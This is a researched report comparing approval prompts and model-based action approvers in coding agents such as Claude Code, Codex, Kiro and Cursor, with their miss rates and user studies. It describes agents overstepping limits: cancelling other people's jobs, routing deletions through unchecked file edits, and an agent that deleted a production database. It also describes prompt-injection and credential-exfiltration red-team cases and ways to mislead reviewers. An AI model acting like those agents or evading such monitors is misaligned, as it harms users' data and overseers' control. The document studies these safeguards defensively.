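A better design can avoid much of this trade-off. A passkey is a cryptographic key that a device will use only with the website that created it, so it won't work on a fake page even if the user doesn't notice the page is fake. The user unlocks it with a fingerprint, face or PIN, which can be quicker than typing a password and a number.

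### Which friction helped

The interruptions that worked best were rare. Chrome's new warning kept its effect for months among people who saw at most one a month, whereas Vista's prompts appeared in a third to a half of sessions and few people could explain them. This comparison isn't conclusive, because the prompts also differed in wording, design and accuracy. Within Chrome, people ignored the most common connection error most often, which may have been reasonable if that error was usually harmless.

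Giving people a detail that distinguished one case from another also helped. In 2013, Chrome put the specific problem in the main text of its connection warning. Users ignored 81.8% of warnings about a certificate from an unknown issuer but only 57.4% of those about an expired certificate. Firefox left the details for a second dialog that listed every problem at once, and its users responded much the same way whatever the type of problem. People seem to use specific information if they see it before they decide. Simplifying the general wording, as Google did in 2014, was much less useful.

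Extra steps helped when users couldn't complete them without thinking. Number matching requires information that the victim of a repeated-request attack normally doesn't have. A second or third "continue" button requires no new information, so it delays people without making them reconsider. An approval prompt for an agent could similarly ask the user to type the name of the database the agent is about to delete. That would make a mistaken approval less likely, but typing the name would soon become routine if the agent asked for every command.

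Steering people towards refusal, as Chrome did, suits browser warnings better than approval prompts for coding agents. Someone who leaves a website can usually find another or try again later. A coding agent may need dozens of approvals to finish a task, and nearly all of its requests are likely to be harmless, so encouraging users to refuse would mostly stop useful work. Developers of agents have instead tried to ask less often, which protects users only if another safeguard catches the dangerous actions that no longer trigger a prompt.

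## Claude Code: from approval prompts to an automated approver

Anthropic has cut the number of approval prompts in Claude Code several times since launch, and since August 2026 a language model has replaced most of them by default. The company has published productivity figures and error rates for this automated approver, and outside researchers have tested it. There is therefore more evidence here than in most cases about whether fewer interruptions meant weaker protection.

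### How the prompts disappeared

Claude Code can run on a developer's computer, where it reads and edits files and runs shell commands. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the agent could originally read freely but needed the user's approval to write a file, run a command or use the network. Anthropic thought this could work because most users were developers who understood the commands, but approval fatigue appeared "within weeks".

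Many users avoided prompts by writing allow rules for particular commands or by using bypass mode, which turned almost all prompts off. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands by June 2026. About 5% allowed every command. Another 43% allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad, since a Python program can delete files as easily as a shell command can. These could be percentages of all active users or only of those with allow rules. If the latter, about 24% of all active users had rules this broad.

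A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, meaning the users had switched off the approval prompts. The prompts gave those sessions almost no protection, despite their high nominal overhead.

Experienced users approved fewer actions and interrupted the agent more often than new users did. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reported figures from a study that Anthropic published in February 2026. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching for problems, which works only if they notice the problems in time.

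Anthropic made its first large cut in prompts with a sandbox, which it introduced in October 2025. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that the operating system lets the agent's commands change files only in the working folder and contact only approved servers. Within those limits, commands can run without a prompt. Anthropic found that this reduced prompts by 84% in its internal use.

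Unlike a broad allow rule, the sandbox replaces the prompt with a limit that holds even if nobody is paying attention. But users have to configure it for each new capability, and many useful commands need the network or files elsewhere on the computer. A count of prompts leaves out the setup time and the work the sandbox blocks.

Anthropic then released auto mode, which uses a model to approve actions, on March 24, 2026, the date of Willison's post *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* described it as a research preview for people who wanted to start a large task and walk away. On August 14, it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, but Enterprise customers still had to opt in.

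By December, Anthropic's documentation listed auto mode as the starting mode for interactive terminal sessions on every plan, including Enterprise, from version 2.1.283 of the software. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) recorded the same default on November 12. Enterprise administrators can turn auto mode off. Organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, still start with manual prompts, as do automated runs with no person present to answer.

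In August, Anthropic also stopped charging Pro, Max, Ultra and Team users for the classifier's tokens, which removed one reason to switch the classifier off. On Enterprise plans, separate classifier calls still count towards usage, although Anthropic's servers increasingly run the checks as part of the session's ordinary requests.

### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* divides the agent's actions into three tiers:

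1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, run immediately. So do actions that match the user's narrower allow rules.
2. File edits inside the project folder also run without a check.
3. Everything else goes to a classifier, including shell commands, web requests, edits outside the project and the launch of further agents.

Anthropic says the second tier spares routine coding the classifier's latency, and that developers can review the edits later through version control. This is an example of a company checking less to save time. It is sensible for ordinary source code, though version control can restore only what someone has already saved to it. Some project files also control live systems, and Anthropic now sends edits to certain protected files to the classifier.

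In other ways, auto mode is stricter than the setup it replaced. It suspends allow rules that would let the agent run almost anything, such as a rule for all Python commands. A developer who had such a rule therefore gets fewer prompts, even though more of the agent's actions are checked.

The classifier is a separate language model, by default Claude Sonnet 5. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Anthropic leaves out the explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision, and the results because attackers can plant instructions in web pages and files. In the company's tests, adding both kinds of text made the classifier worse at detecting overreach. But without them, if an agent asks to cancel job "abc123", the classifier may have no way to tell whose job that is.

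The check is a cascade, like the one in Anthropic's jailbreak classifiers. The first stage is instructed to block when in doubt and outputs a single token, yes or no. If it flags the action, the second stage reads almost the same input and reasons in writing before deciding. The server can therefore reuse most of the first stage's computation, much as Uber's guardrail does.

Both stages apply rules against actions such as mass deletion, changes to production systems and sending private data elsewhere. A user can clear many of these blocks by giving specific permission. For example, a user who allows the agent to "force-push", which overwrites a project's shared history, must also name the branch.

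When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries to find a safer method. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action. If the classifier fails to return a usable answer, Claude Code blocks the action, so a technical fault delays the agent but doesn't let anything through.

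Anthropic describes the overhead of auto mode only loosely, as one extra round trip to a server for each check and a small number of extra tokens. Its accounts give much more detail about errors than about delay, the opposite of what critics of overhead figures would expect.

### What the second stage gives up

Anthropic tested each stage on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, 52 real cases of overreach, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data out of a company.

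| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreach missed | Artificial data theft missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage reduces false blocks from 850 to 40 per 10,000 harmless actions, but it also raises missed cases of overreach from three or four out of 52 to about nine. Of the actions the first stage flagged, it releases about 95% of the harmless ones and about 11% of the overreaching ones.

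If one action in 1,000 is overreach, there would be about ten cases for every 10,000 harmless actions. The second stage would let through about one more of those ten while preventing 810 false blocks. Adding the second stage is worthwhile unless a missed case does more than about 780 times as much harm as a false block. If a false block delays the agent by 20 seconds, the threshold is a little over four hours of lost time. Deleting a spare copy of some code would set work back by less than that, but deleting a production database would do far more harm.

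Because of the fallback rule, using only the first, stricter stage would bring back many of the prompts that people had stopped reading. At a false-block rate of 8.5%, an agent would reach 20 blocks after about 235 harmless actions, and Claude Code would start prompting the user again. With both stages, reaching 20 blocks would take about 5,000 harmless actions.

The two stages together miss more than the first stage alone. Anthropic accepted those misses to avoid interrupting harmless work, much as Uber preferred a guardrail that blocked fewer customers. Latency doesn't explain this trade, because the second stage adds time and computing.

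The 17% figure is also imprecise. It comes from nine misses in 52 cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. A user who says "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposal to merge code) hasn't agreed to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

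Anthropic wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for people who approve every action carefully, but it is clearly an improvement for people in bypass mode. The new default's effect on safety therefore depends on how carefully people were reading the prompts.

### The test with 1,053 paid testers

In Anthropic's usage data, users were approving 97% of permission prompts by August, compared with 93% in the company's earlier accounts. They rejected 39% of the plans that Claude proposed before starting work. Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign that people think about plans but click through prompts.

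That may be true, but people also reject plans because they prefer a different design, which has nothing to do with safety. As with Vista's prompts, a high approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. The rise from 93% to 97% could have happened because users became less attentive, newer models made fewer bad requests, or the most sceptical users had already changed modes.

To measure attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company for what the testers believed was a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which did not run even if the tester approved it. Anthropic then compared the testers' answers with auto mode's decisions on the same commands.

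Testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). The published totals also show how often the two agreed:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

Adding a tester's review after auto mode would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Of the 116 commands auto mode allowed, testers refused six, or about 5%. They were no better at spotting the cases the classifier missed.

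The catch rate also fell during sessions, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like habituation, which is expected from earlier studies of security prompts. Some of the drop could instead reflect differences between testers, since those who clicked quickly would reach 50 prompts sooner and may have been less careful from the start. Fatigue also can't explain most of the failures, because testers missed about 83% of the commands even early on. Showing people fewer prompts might help, but these results don't suggest it would make them good reviewers.

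This is strong evidence that casual approval of routine prompts offers little protection. Auto mode caught 6.5 times as many commands as the testers did, so real users could do several times better than the testers and still catch fewer than auto mode. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepted that auto mode was better than constant approval requests but noted that it still missed 11% of the commands.

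The study is weaker evidence about a developer working on an important project, because the testers had no data of their own to lose. They also lacked the knowledge that makes a user's approval valuable, such as which database is live or which branch belongs to a colleague. A developer may recognise a wrong name that a stranger or a classifier would miss.

The choice of planted commands probably helped auto mode too. A clearly dangerous command unrelated to the task is relatively easy for a classifier to catch, because the classifier can compare it with the user's request. Real overreach usually resembles the task, which may be why auto mode missed 17% of the real cases and only 11% of the planted ones.

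Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless prompts the testers refused or how many auto mode would have blocked in the same sessions. Those numbers matter because a classifier that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 commands. The 0.4% false-block rate from March suggests that auto mode rarely blocked harmless commands, but Anthropic has since changed the classifier.

### Accidents and output in real use

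Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety system had already flagged, from accounts that allowed use of their data. A model scored how much harm each session involved and how clearly the user had requested it. On the ten-point harm scale, zero meant a reversible change to a local file and seven meant damage such as deleting rows from a production database.

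Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of severity level seven or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was lower in auto mode at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These were real accidents, which makes them more relevant than a planted prompt. But users had chosen their own mode, and some choose manual approval because the work is dangerous. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who turns off auto mode for work on production infrastructure and verifies each action by hand. If many people do this, manual sessions will include more of the work that could cause a serious accident. The gap could then appear even if both modes were equally safe.

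The comparison could also favour manual approval because people tend to use auto mode for longer tasks, which give the agent more chances to cause harm in each session. The safety system might flag the two kinds of session for different reasons. A fairer test would randomly assign similar tasks to each mode and count accidents in all sessions, flagged or not.

The productivity figures have the same weakness. Anthropic reports that auto mode users at Team and Enterprise customers produce about 25% more pull requests. But the most enthusiastic users may have adopted auto mode first, and they might have produced more code without it. A count of pull requests also doesn't measure the quality of the code or the time colleagues spent reviewing it.

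Vorwerck writes that in long or parallel sessions, human oversight "becomes the bottleneck". She reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Here she describes oversight almost entirely as lost speed, and bypass mode would probably score even better on time between interruptions. But the article also cites the classifier's catch rate, so Anthropic was not promoting speed alone.

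Gusto found that about 10% of its sessions included at least one block. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful without slowing legitimate work, but the figure alone isn't enough to show that. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless actions that reach the classifier would have about a 10% chance of including a false block. All of Gusto's blocks could therefore have been mistakes, though one of its engineers said the blocks he saw made sense.

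### Attacks on auto mode

Auto mode has to prevent attacks as well as accidents. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic then cut the classifier's miss rate from 12% to 7% by giving it more information, including whether a code repository was public and whether it held unsaved changes. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

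In another test, Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt injection attacks ten times each, hiding instructions in material that the agent would read. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But even in bypass mode, only 0.09% of attempts against Anthropic's latest models succeeded, or about two out of 2,160 if each of the three models faced all 720. The models resisted almost all of these attacks without auto mode, so it could have added very little protection in this test.

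Willison wanted more independent confirmation. He imagined a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download model files with a particular tool before running the tests. The tool would secretly steal data, but the command would look like a normal part of the job, and he doubted any version of auto mode could stop it. He preferred to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

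An internal exercise at Anthropic supports that preference. In February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code instructions that included sending out the employee's cloud credentials. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. A classifier that looks for departures from the user's wishes would not have flagged this, because the instructions came from the user. A sandbox that blocked access to the credentials or to the outside server would have prevented it. Anthropic has since changed the classifier, which is now meant never to approve sending out private data, even if the user asks for it.

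### When the user doesn't state the limits

The least favourable results for auto mode come from Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. In April, they gave Claude Code 128 operations tasks, such as cancelling old computing jobs and deleting old files. The requests made the goal clear but often did not specify the exact targets. For example, a user might ask the agent to cancel "the stale jobs" in a range of tickets when some jobs in that range belonged to someone else.

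The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them affected targets outside the permitted set. Auto mode let through 115 of those (81.0%) and blocked 19.8% of the permitted actions. With the same model, Claude completed 29.7% of tasks safely in bypass mode and only 32.8% in auto mode.

The exemption for file edits contributed to these failures. Ji and colleagues write that "dangerous actions go through whatever tool is available." When the usual command for a task was unavailable, the agent sometimes edited the file that listed the jobs or stored objects, which had the same effect. More than a third of its actions were file edits that no classifier checked, including 51 of the harmful ones.

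But the exemption explains only a small part of the 81%. Of the 91 harmful actions that the classifier examined, it missed 64, or 70.3%. If it had also examined the 51 edits and caught the same proportion, it would have stopped about 15 more, and the overall miss rate would still have been about 70%. Exempting the edits to save latency made auto mode weaker on these tasks, but most of the failures were actions that the classifier examined and missed.

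Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their result with Anthropic's 17%. They deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets next to each other, so their figure doesn't estimate how often auto mode fails in ordinary work. Another limitation is that a language model labelled the actions, although a person who checked 50 of them agreed with 44 of its labels.

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated the 128 tasks in November with a newer Claude Code, counting only actions that reached the classifier. The classifier blocked 11 of 24 harmful actions (46%) and 19 of 52 permitted ones (37%), a difference small enough to be chance. Its 54% miss rate on harmful actions is only a rough estimate, because when Yang and colleagues resubmitted the same 24 actions, it missed ten on one occasion and 16 on another.

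Yang and colleagues tested three coding agents. Their main finding was that 132 of the 143 harmful actions broke a rule stated neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. The classifier had no way to determine, for instance, that the user wanted to delete only their own files. They then added a sentence to each request stating whose items the agent could change, in which environment and for which project.

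| Test of auto mode | Harmful actions | Missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, real overreach | 52 | 17% | 0.4% (separate sample) |
| Anthropic, planted commands | 1,053 | 11% | Not reported |
| Ji and colleagues, all actions | 142 | 81% | 20% |
| Ji and colleagues, classifier only | 91 | 70% | 32% |
| Yang and colleagues, original requests | 24 | 54% | 37% |
| Yang and colleagues, limits stated | 24 | 8% | 2% |

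With the limits stated, the classifier missed only two of the 24 actions and blocked much less of the harmless work. When Claude Code ran the tasks again with the extra sentence, it proposed no harmful actions, and the share of tasks that ended correctly rose from 25% to 94%. Writing that sentence takes a user a few seconds and may provide more protection, and more finished work, than dozens of approval prompts.

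Real users would do less well, because Yang and colleagues took their sentences from the benchmark's answers, which were complete and correct. People often don't realise that a limit needs stating until they see an agent about to cross it. A clarifying question could help at that point. But according to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode encourages Claude to keep working rather than ask such questions, unless the user's instructions depend on them. This reduces interruptions but may remove the easiest chance to correct a misunderstanding.

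The stress tests didn't include people, so they can't show whether manual approval would have worked better. The person who made the request would at least know which jobs were theirs, an advantage Anthropic's paid testers didn't have. To measure how much protection is lost under the new default, researchers would need to compare auto mode with developers approving actions on their own projects.

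Users can also keep a few prompts and let the classifier handle the rest. An "ask rule" makes Claude Code request approval for a chosen command even in auto mode. A manager at the healthcare company Garner Health set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. Judging by browser warnings, a developer who sees two such prompts a day will probably read them more carefully than one who sees two hundred about routine commands.

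## Codex, Kiro, Cursor and other coding agents

Anthropic's competitors also replaced many of their approval prompts in 2026. By November, OpenAI, Amazon, Cursor and Microsoft all offered a mode in which a model approves actions that once needed a person's permission. All four say this reduces interruptions, but only OpenAI has published figures for how many dangerous actions its approver misses.

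### What agents relied on in April 2026

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveys 59 papers, 21 agent systems in real use and 26 security plug-ins as of April 2026, and sorts the defences into five types.

| Defence | How it works | Papers | Systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope settings | The user limits which folders, tools or networks the agent can reach | 4 | 16 |
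| Runtime approval | The user allows or refuses individual actions | 5 | 15 |
| Written policies | The user writes rules for the agent | 13 | 14 |
| Trust labels | The user marks which sources of data are trustworthy | 8 | 0 |
| Intent checking | A model compares each action with the user's request | 5 | 0 |

Wang and colleagues say researchers favour the two types no company had adopted. Their counts only partly support this, because more papers dealt with written policies than with either type. But they also cite 41 defences, 15 of which used a language model to judge what the user wanted.

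Wang and colleagues argue that every type of control forces a trade-off between mental burden and security. Approval prompts give a strong guarantee but wear people out. Scope settings are moderate on both, but they tend to loosen over time because users keep clicking "always allow", and only two of the systems offered a way to tighten them again. They trace one serious accident, in which Replit's agent deleted a production database in July 2025, to a sandbox whose limits were too broad. Formal policies can be strict but are hard to write, while rules in ordinary English work only if the agent obeys them. Intent checking requires no effort from users, but they can't see it working or tell why it blocked something.

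These ratings are judgements, and the one for approval prompts looks too generous. A prompt guarantees only that someone clicks a button before the action runs. Anthropic's paid testers clicked "approve" on 86% of the dangerous commands they saw, so a heavy burden on users can undermine the protection that is supposed to justify it.

Wang and colleagues also wrote that "no deployed system trusts an LLM alone" to decide whether an action is safe. They took the agreement among 21 systems as evidence that human participation is more reliable than a model's judgement. The first claim was already doubtful, because Anthropic had released auto mode in March and OpenAI released a similar feature in late April. Both essentially check intent by comparing an action with what the user asked for. A narrower version of the claim still holds, since these approvers work alongside sandboxes, users' rules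 or a fallback to manual approval. But when an approver allows an action, no person judges it.

The speed of the change also weakens the argument from adoption. Companies may have relied on prompts in April because prompts are easy to build. Wang and colleagues have a better argument, which is that even a perfect model couldn't know the limits that users never state. The tests of Claude Code with unstated limits support this.

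In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June. They found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and an automated reviewer they could barely control. For example, when Michael and Roesner set a tool in the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", Claude still created an email draft without asking. Browser records showed that the software had marked the action as not requiring approval. The only other settings were to always allow the tool or to block it.

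Michael and Roesner also reviewed 21 research proposals for permission systems. Twelve tried to reduce the effort for users, twelve enforced their rules without relying on a model's judgement, and five did both. A system can therefore be designed to prompt users less often without leaving the decision to a model. But six proposals did not specify which attacks or failures they were meant to stop, which makes their protection hard to assess.

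### Codex Auto-review

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, normally runs commands in a sandbox and needs permission for actions that go beyond it, such as using the network or editing files elsewhere on the computer. Before April 2026, users could answer these requests themselves or choose Full Access, which removed the requests and the sandbox's limits. Auto-review keeps the sandbox but sends the requests to a separate model instead of the user.

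*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them to run without review. Each of the other 720 would have interrupted the user under manual approval. Auto-review approved 713 of these and denied seven. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. Auto-review therefore reduced interruptions from 720 to three, in line with the roughly 200-fold reduction OpenAI announced.

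OpenAI also published results on artificial dangerous cases. Auto-review missed 9.7% of cases of overreach, such as irreversible operations or unintended transfers of data. It missed only 0.7% of prompt injection attacks, but that figure covers only attacks that run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. When Trębacz and colleagues included attacks that deleted or tampered with data, the miss rate rose to 9.8%. They explain in a footnote that the reviewer mostly allowed these because it judged them not serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed. If so, the 9.8% figure overstates the danger, but readers who look only at the main table will see the much lower 0.7%.

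If all seven denials in the illustration were correct and the 9.7% miss rate held in real use, Auto-review would let through fewer than one dangerous action in every 10,000. That estimate excludes harm from actions inside the sandbox, which Auto-review does not check. It also assumes that real overreach is as easy to detect as OpenAI's artificial cases, but Anthropic's classifier did worse on real cases than on planted ones.

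In OpenAI's test, Auto-review approved 99.1% of the requests that users had approved. If the users were always right, it wrongly blocked the other 0.9%. But OpenAI built Auto-review partly because users approve commands they don't understand, so some of those blocks may have been correct.

Trębacz and colleagues also acknowledge that testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands, and that a model that deliberately hid its intentions could make a harmful request look harmless. They write that Auto-review "sacrifices speed for security" compared with Full Access. It still saves a lot of time over manual approval.

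Some users notice only the overhead of auto-review. In *What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a user asked whether the reviewer counted against paid usage and how to disable it. Auto-review was off by default when Michael and Roesner tested Codex, so a user who found it expensive could go back to approval prompts or to Full Access.

### Kiro's "Approve for me"

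Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, followed in November. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) gives a week of data from interactive sessions in its command-line version. Kiro had asked permission before 15.8% of tool calls, and users had approved 97.1% of the requests. In 13.4% of sessions, users had started with "trust-all-tools", a setting that turns the prompts off.

Giri and Raina conclude that constant prompts created a risk of people missing unsafe actions, which fits the evidence from Claude Code.

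With "Approve for me" turned on, Kiro first applies any rules the user has written to allow, deny or always ask about an action. If no rule covers it, a language model from Anthropic reviews it, with three possible results:

1. If the model judges the action safe, Kiro runs it. Giri and Raina show it adding a line to a project's list of changes.
2. If the model judges the action unsafe, Kiro blocks it. In their example, the command would have turned off a project's Git hooks, scripts that can check code before a developer saves or shares it.
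3. If the model can't decide, Kiro asks the user.

After blocking an action in three consecutive steps, Kiro also goes back to asking the user for approval and explains why the model rejected the action. In the example, the agent tries to display a file of Amazon cloud credentials.

Referring doubtful cases to a person is a sensible use of that person's attention. A reviewer that can only allow or block must still choose one when a request is ambiguous, and its errors raise either the miss rate or the false-block rate. But referral helps only if the model can detect when it is uncertain. Claude Code's classifier often misread vague instructions as permission, and a reviewer that made the same mistake with high confidence would not refer the case to a person.

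Amazon tested the feature with its own staff for two weeks and published figures from one of those weeks. Rules settled about 70% of actions, and the model reviewed the other 30%. Of the reviewed actions, about 97% ran without a prompt, 2% went to the user and under 1% were blocked.

| Per 1,000 actions | Earlier prompts | "Approve for me" |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to the user | 158 | about 6 |
| Refused by the user | 4 or 5 | not reported |
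| Blocked by the model | none | fewer than 3 |

By this rough comparison, prompts fell by a factor of about 26. The model blocked or questioned up to nine actions per 1,000, about twice as many as users had refused. The model may have checked more closely than users did, but the two samples came from different groups of people, and Amazon doesn't say how many of the blocked actions were dangerous. Amazon reports that the median review took less than a second, but it has published no miss rate.

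The feature is off by default, and Amazon charges for the actions the model reviews. People who answer prompts by hand have a good reason to pay, because the feature saves them time. People who use "trust-all-tools" would gain the most protection, but they would also take on a charge, a short delay and an occasional interruption.

### Cursor's sandbox and classifier

Cursor first reduced prompts with a sandbox. In *Agent Sandboxing*, a forum post about version 2.0 of its software, the company said it had built the sandbox instead of a very detailed system of allow rules. It said the sandbox "maintains the existing level of security" while reducing the number of interactions. In a February 2026 blog entry, Cursor went further, saying the aim was to reduce interruptions "while improving security". Sandboxed agents stopped 40% less often than unsandboxed ones, according to The Bitcoin Street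 Journal's *Cursor enhances agent security with sandboxing on macOS, Linux, Windows* (2026).

A sandbox can justify such claims without a miss rate if its limits cover the main dangers. According to Cursor's *Run Modes*, sandboxed commands can't write outside approved folders or contact arbitrary servers. By default, though, the agent can read files elsewhere on the computer without asking. In October, Cursor added a stricter optional setting that requires approval for such reads.

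Cursor's second step was its own Auto-review, which became the recommended default in May 2026. Approved commands run immediately, other shell commands run in the sandbox if they can, and a classifier examines the rest. A week earlier, Cursor had stopped offering new users "Ask Every Time", but they can still get the same behaviour by leaving their list of approved commands empty.

Gomes and McPeak write that they wanted a small, inexpensive model for Cursor's classifier because the agent has to wait for each decision. They also ran the classifier over the agent's existing connection to avoid another trip to a server. But the models that reasoned least were not always the fastest. Some had trouble applying the rules, so they took longer and then gave worse answers. Cursor also lets the classifier read files before it decides. This takes time, but a command that runs a script may look harmless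 even if the script is not.

Gomes and McPeak describe testing the classifier on 6,122 labelled examples from the company's own sessions, adding artificial dangerous cases, and repeating tests to find decisions that changed from one run to the next. Cursor could therefore calculate a miss rate, at least for the artificial cases, but it has published only how often the classifier interrupts work. The classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it checks, and about 7% of chats include an interruption. Readers can't tell whether 4% is too strict or too lenient without knowing how many of those actions were dangerous.

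Not every user of Auto-review deliberately chose it. In the Cursor forum thread *Run mode not respected*, a user complained about a pre-ticked box in an approval prompt. Clicking "Run" without unticking it switched the user from a list of approved commands to Auto-review. Cursor's representative agreed that the prompt wasn't clear enough about consent. The number of people using a lighter mode is therefore weak evidence that they prefer it.

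### GitHub Copilot and VS Code

GitHub was unusually direct about trading protection for speed. When its Copilot agent proposes code, a person normally has to approve the automated workflows, such as tests, that run on it. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) explains that this approval protects secrets the workflows may be able to use but "slows down the feedback loop". In March, GitHub began letting a project's administrators skip the approval so they could work faster "despite the risks".

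The company also loosened approvals in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor. In April, GitHub (2026) announced a choice of permission levels, including Autopilot, in which agents approve their own actions. Version 1.124 then seems to have made Autopilot available to everyone without turning it on for every session. Techzine reported that the update had enabled Autopilot by default, but Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* lists manual approval as the default.

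Microsoft's documentation now describes a middle option, Assisted permissions, in which a model reviews each tool call and the user decides on any it doesn't approve. Microsoft says this "reduces approval interruptions". It warns that the model can make mistakes but gives no error rates. Sessions that run in a separate working copy of the project, called a worktree, always allow every action. A worktree protects the developer's own copy from unwanted edits, but by itself it doesn't stop a command from reaching the network or other files.

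At the same time, large customers have received more control. GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* (2026) describes a setting, introduced in June, that lets administrators prevent employees from using bypass mode.

### The benefits that companies announce

| Change | Benefit announced | Figure for that benefit | Miss rate published? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex Auto-review | Fewer interruptions, and more safety than Full Access | About 200 times fewer stops | Yes: 9.7% for overreach, 0.7% or 9.8% for prompt injection |
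| Kiro "Approve for me" | Fewer interruptions | About 97% of reviewed actions run without a prompt | No |
| Cursor's sandbox | Fewer interruptions, with equal or better security | 40% fewer stops | No |
| Cursor's Auto-review | Longer work with fewer prompts, and safer execution | About 7% of chats interrupted | No |
| Copilot's Assisted permissions | Fewer interruptions | None | No |
| Copilot's workflow setting | Faster feedback | None | No |

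These announcements usually report interruptions, and none gives a figure for finished work comparable to Anthropic's count of pull requests. Companies can count interruptions from ordinary usage records, but to calculate a miss rate they have to decide which actions are dangerous and collect enough examples. A poor result could also embarrass them.

When a company doesn't publish how often its check misses unsafe actions, customers can compare little except interruptions, though the check may still be effective and may have been tested. *Auto-review Run Mode*, Cursor's announcement of its classifier, promises "fewer approval prompts and safer execution", but the company later published numbers only on approval prompts.

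The code editor Zed turns on a sandbox by default because, its developers argue, agents can't be trusted to determine what a user would want. The agent can't write outside the project's folders, change its Git records or use the network unless the user loosens the rules. The sandbox also avoids many permission prompts, and its protection doesn't depend on a model's judgement.

### What developers do with the prompts

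For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These answers probably overstate how careful respondents were, since 70.1% also said they paid close attention to permissions.

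Many developers themselves judge approval prompts by how much they slow work down. One told Salerno and colleagues that approvals defeat the purpose of working faster if "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another described having three hours to deliver some work, reading none of the code and testing it afterwards. Users' deadlines therefore create some of the pressure for lighter checks, regardless of the figures companies advertise.

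In the survey, 76.6% of developers said they looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. If they do this in practice, manual approval may catch a larger share of serious mistakes than an average catch rate would suggest. Salerno and colleagues didn't observe the developers' decisions, so this is untested.

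*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other respondents, a difference small enough to be chance. A developer can read every line of the finished code and still miss a command that copied a password, because the command doesn't appear in the code.

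The 61% figure sounds worse than it is, because Wu and colleagues counted anyone who often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The most common was using the internet or connected tools (36% of respondents), which is often harmless. The least common was reading secrets or other sensitive files, but 21% still often approved this without close review.

Developers who gave their agents more independence also tended to approve more actions without close review, and they used no more safeguards than others. People who worked on safety-critical systems reported less scrutiny than other developers for six of the seven types. Among developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people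 had used agents. The survey can't show why, but these developers may lose little protection if a competent model takes over their routine approvals.

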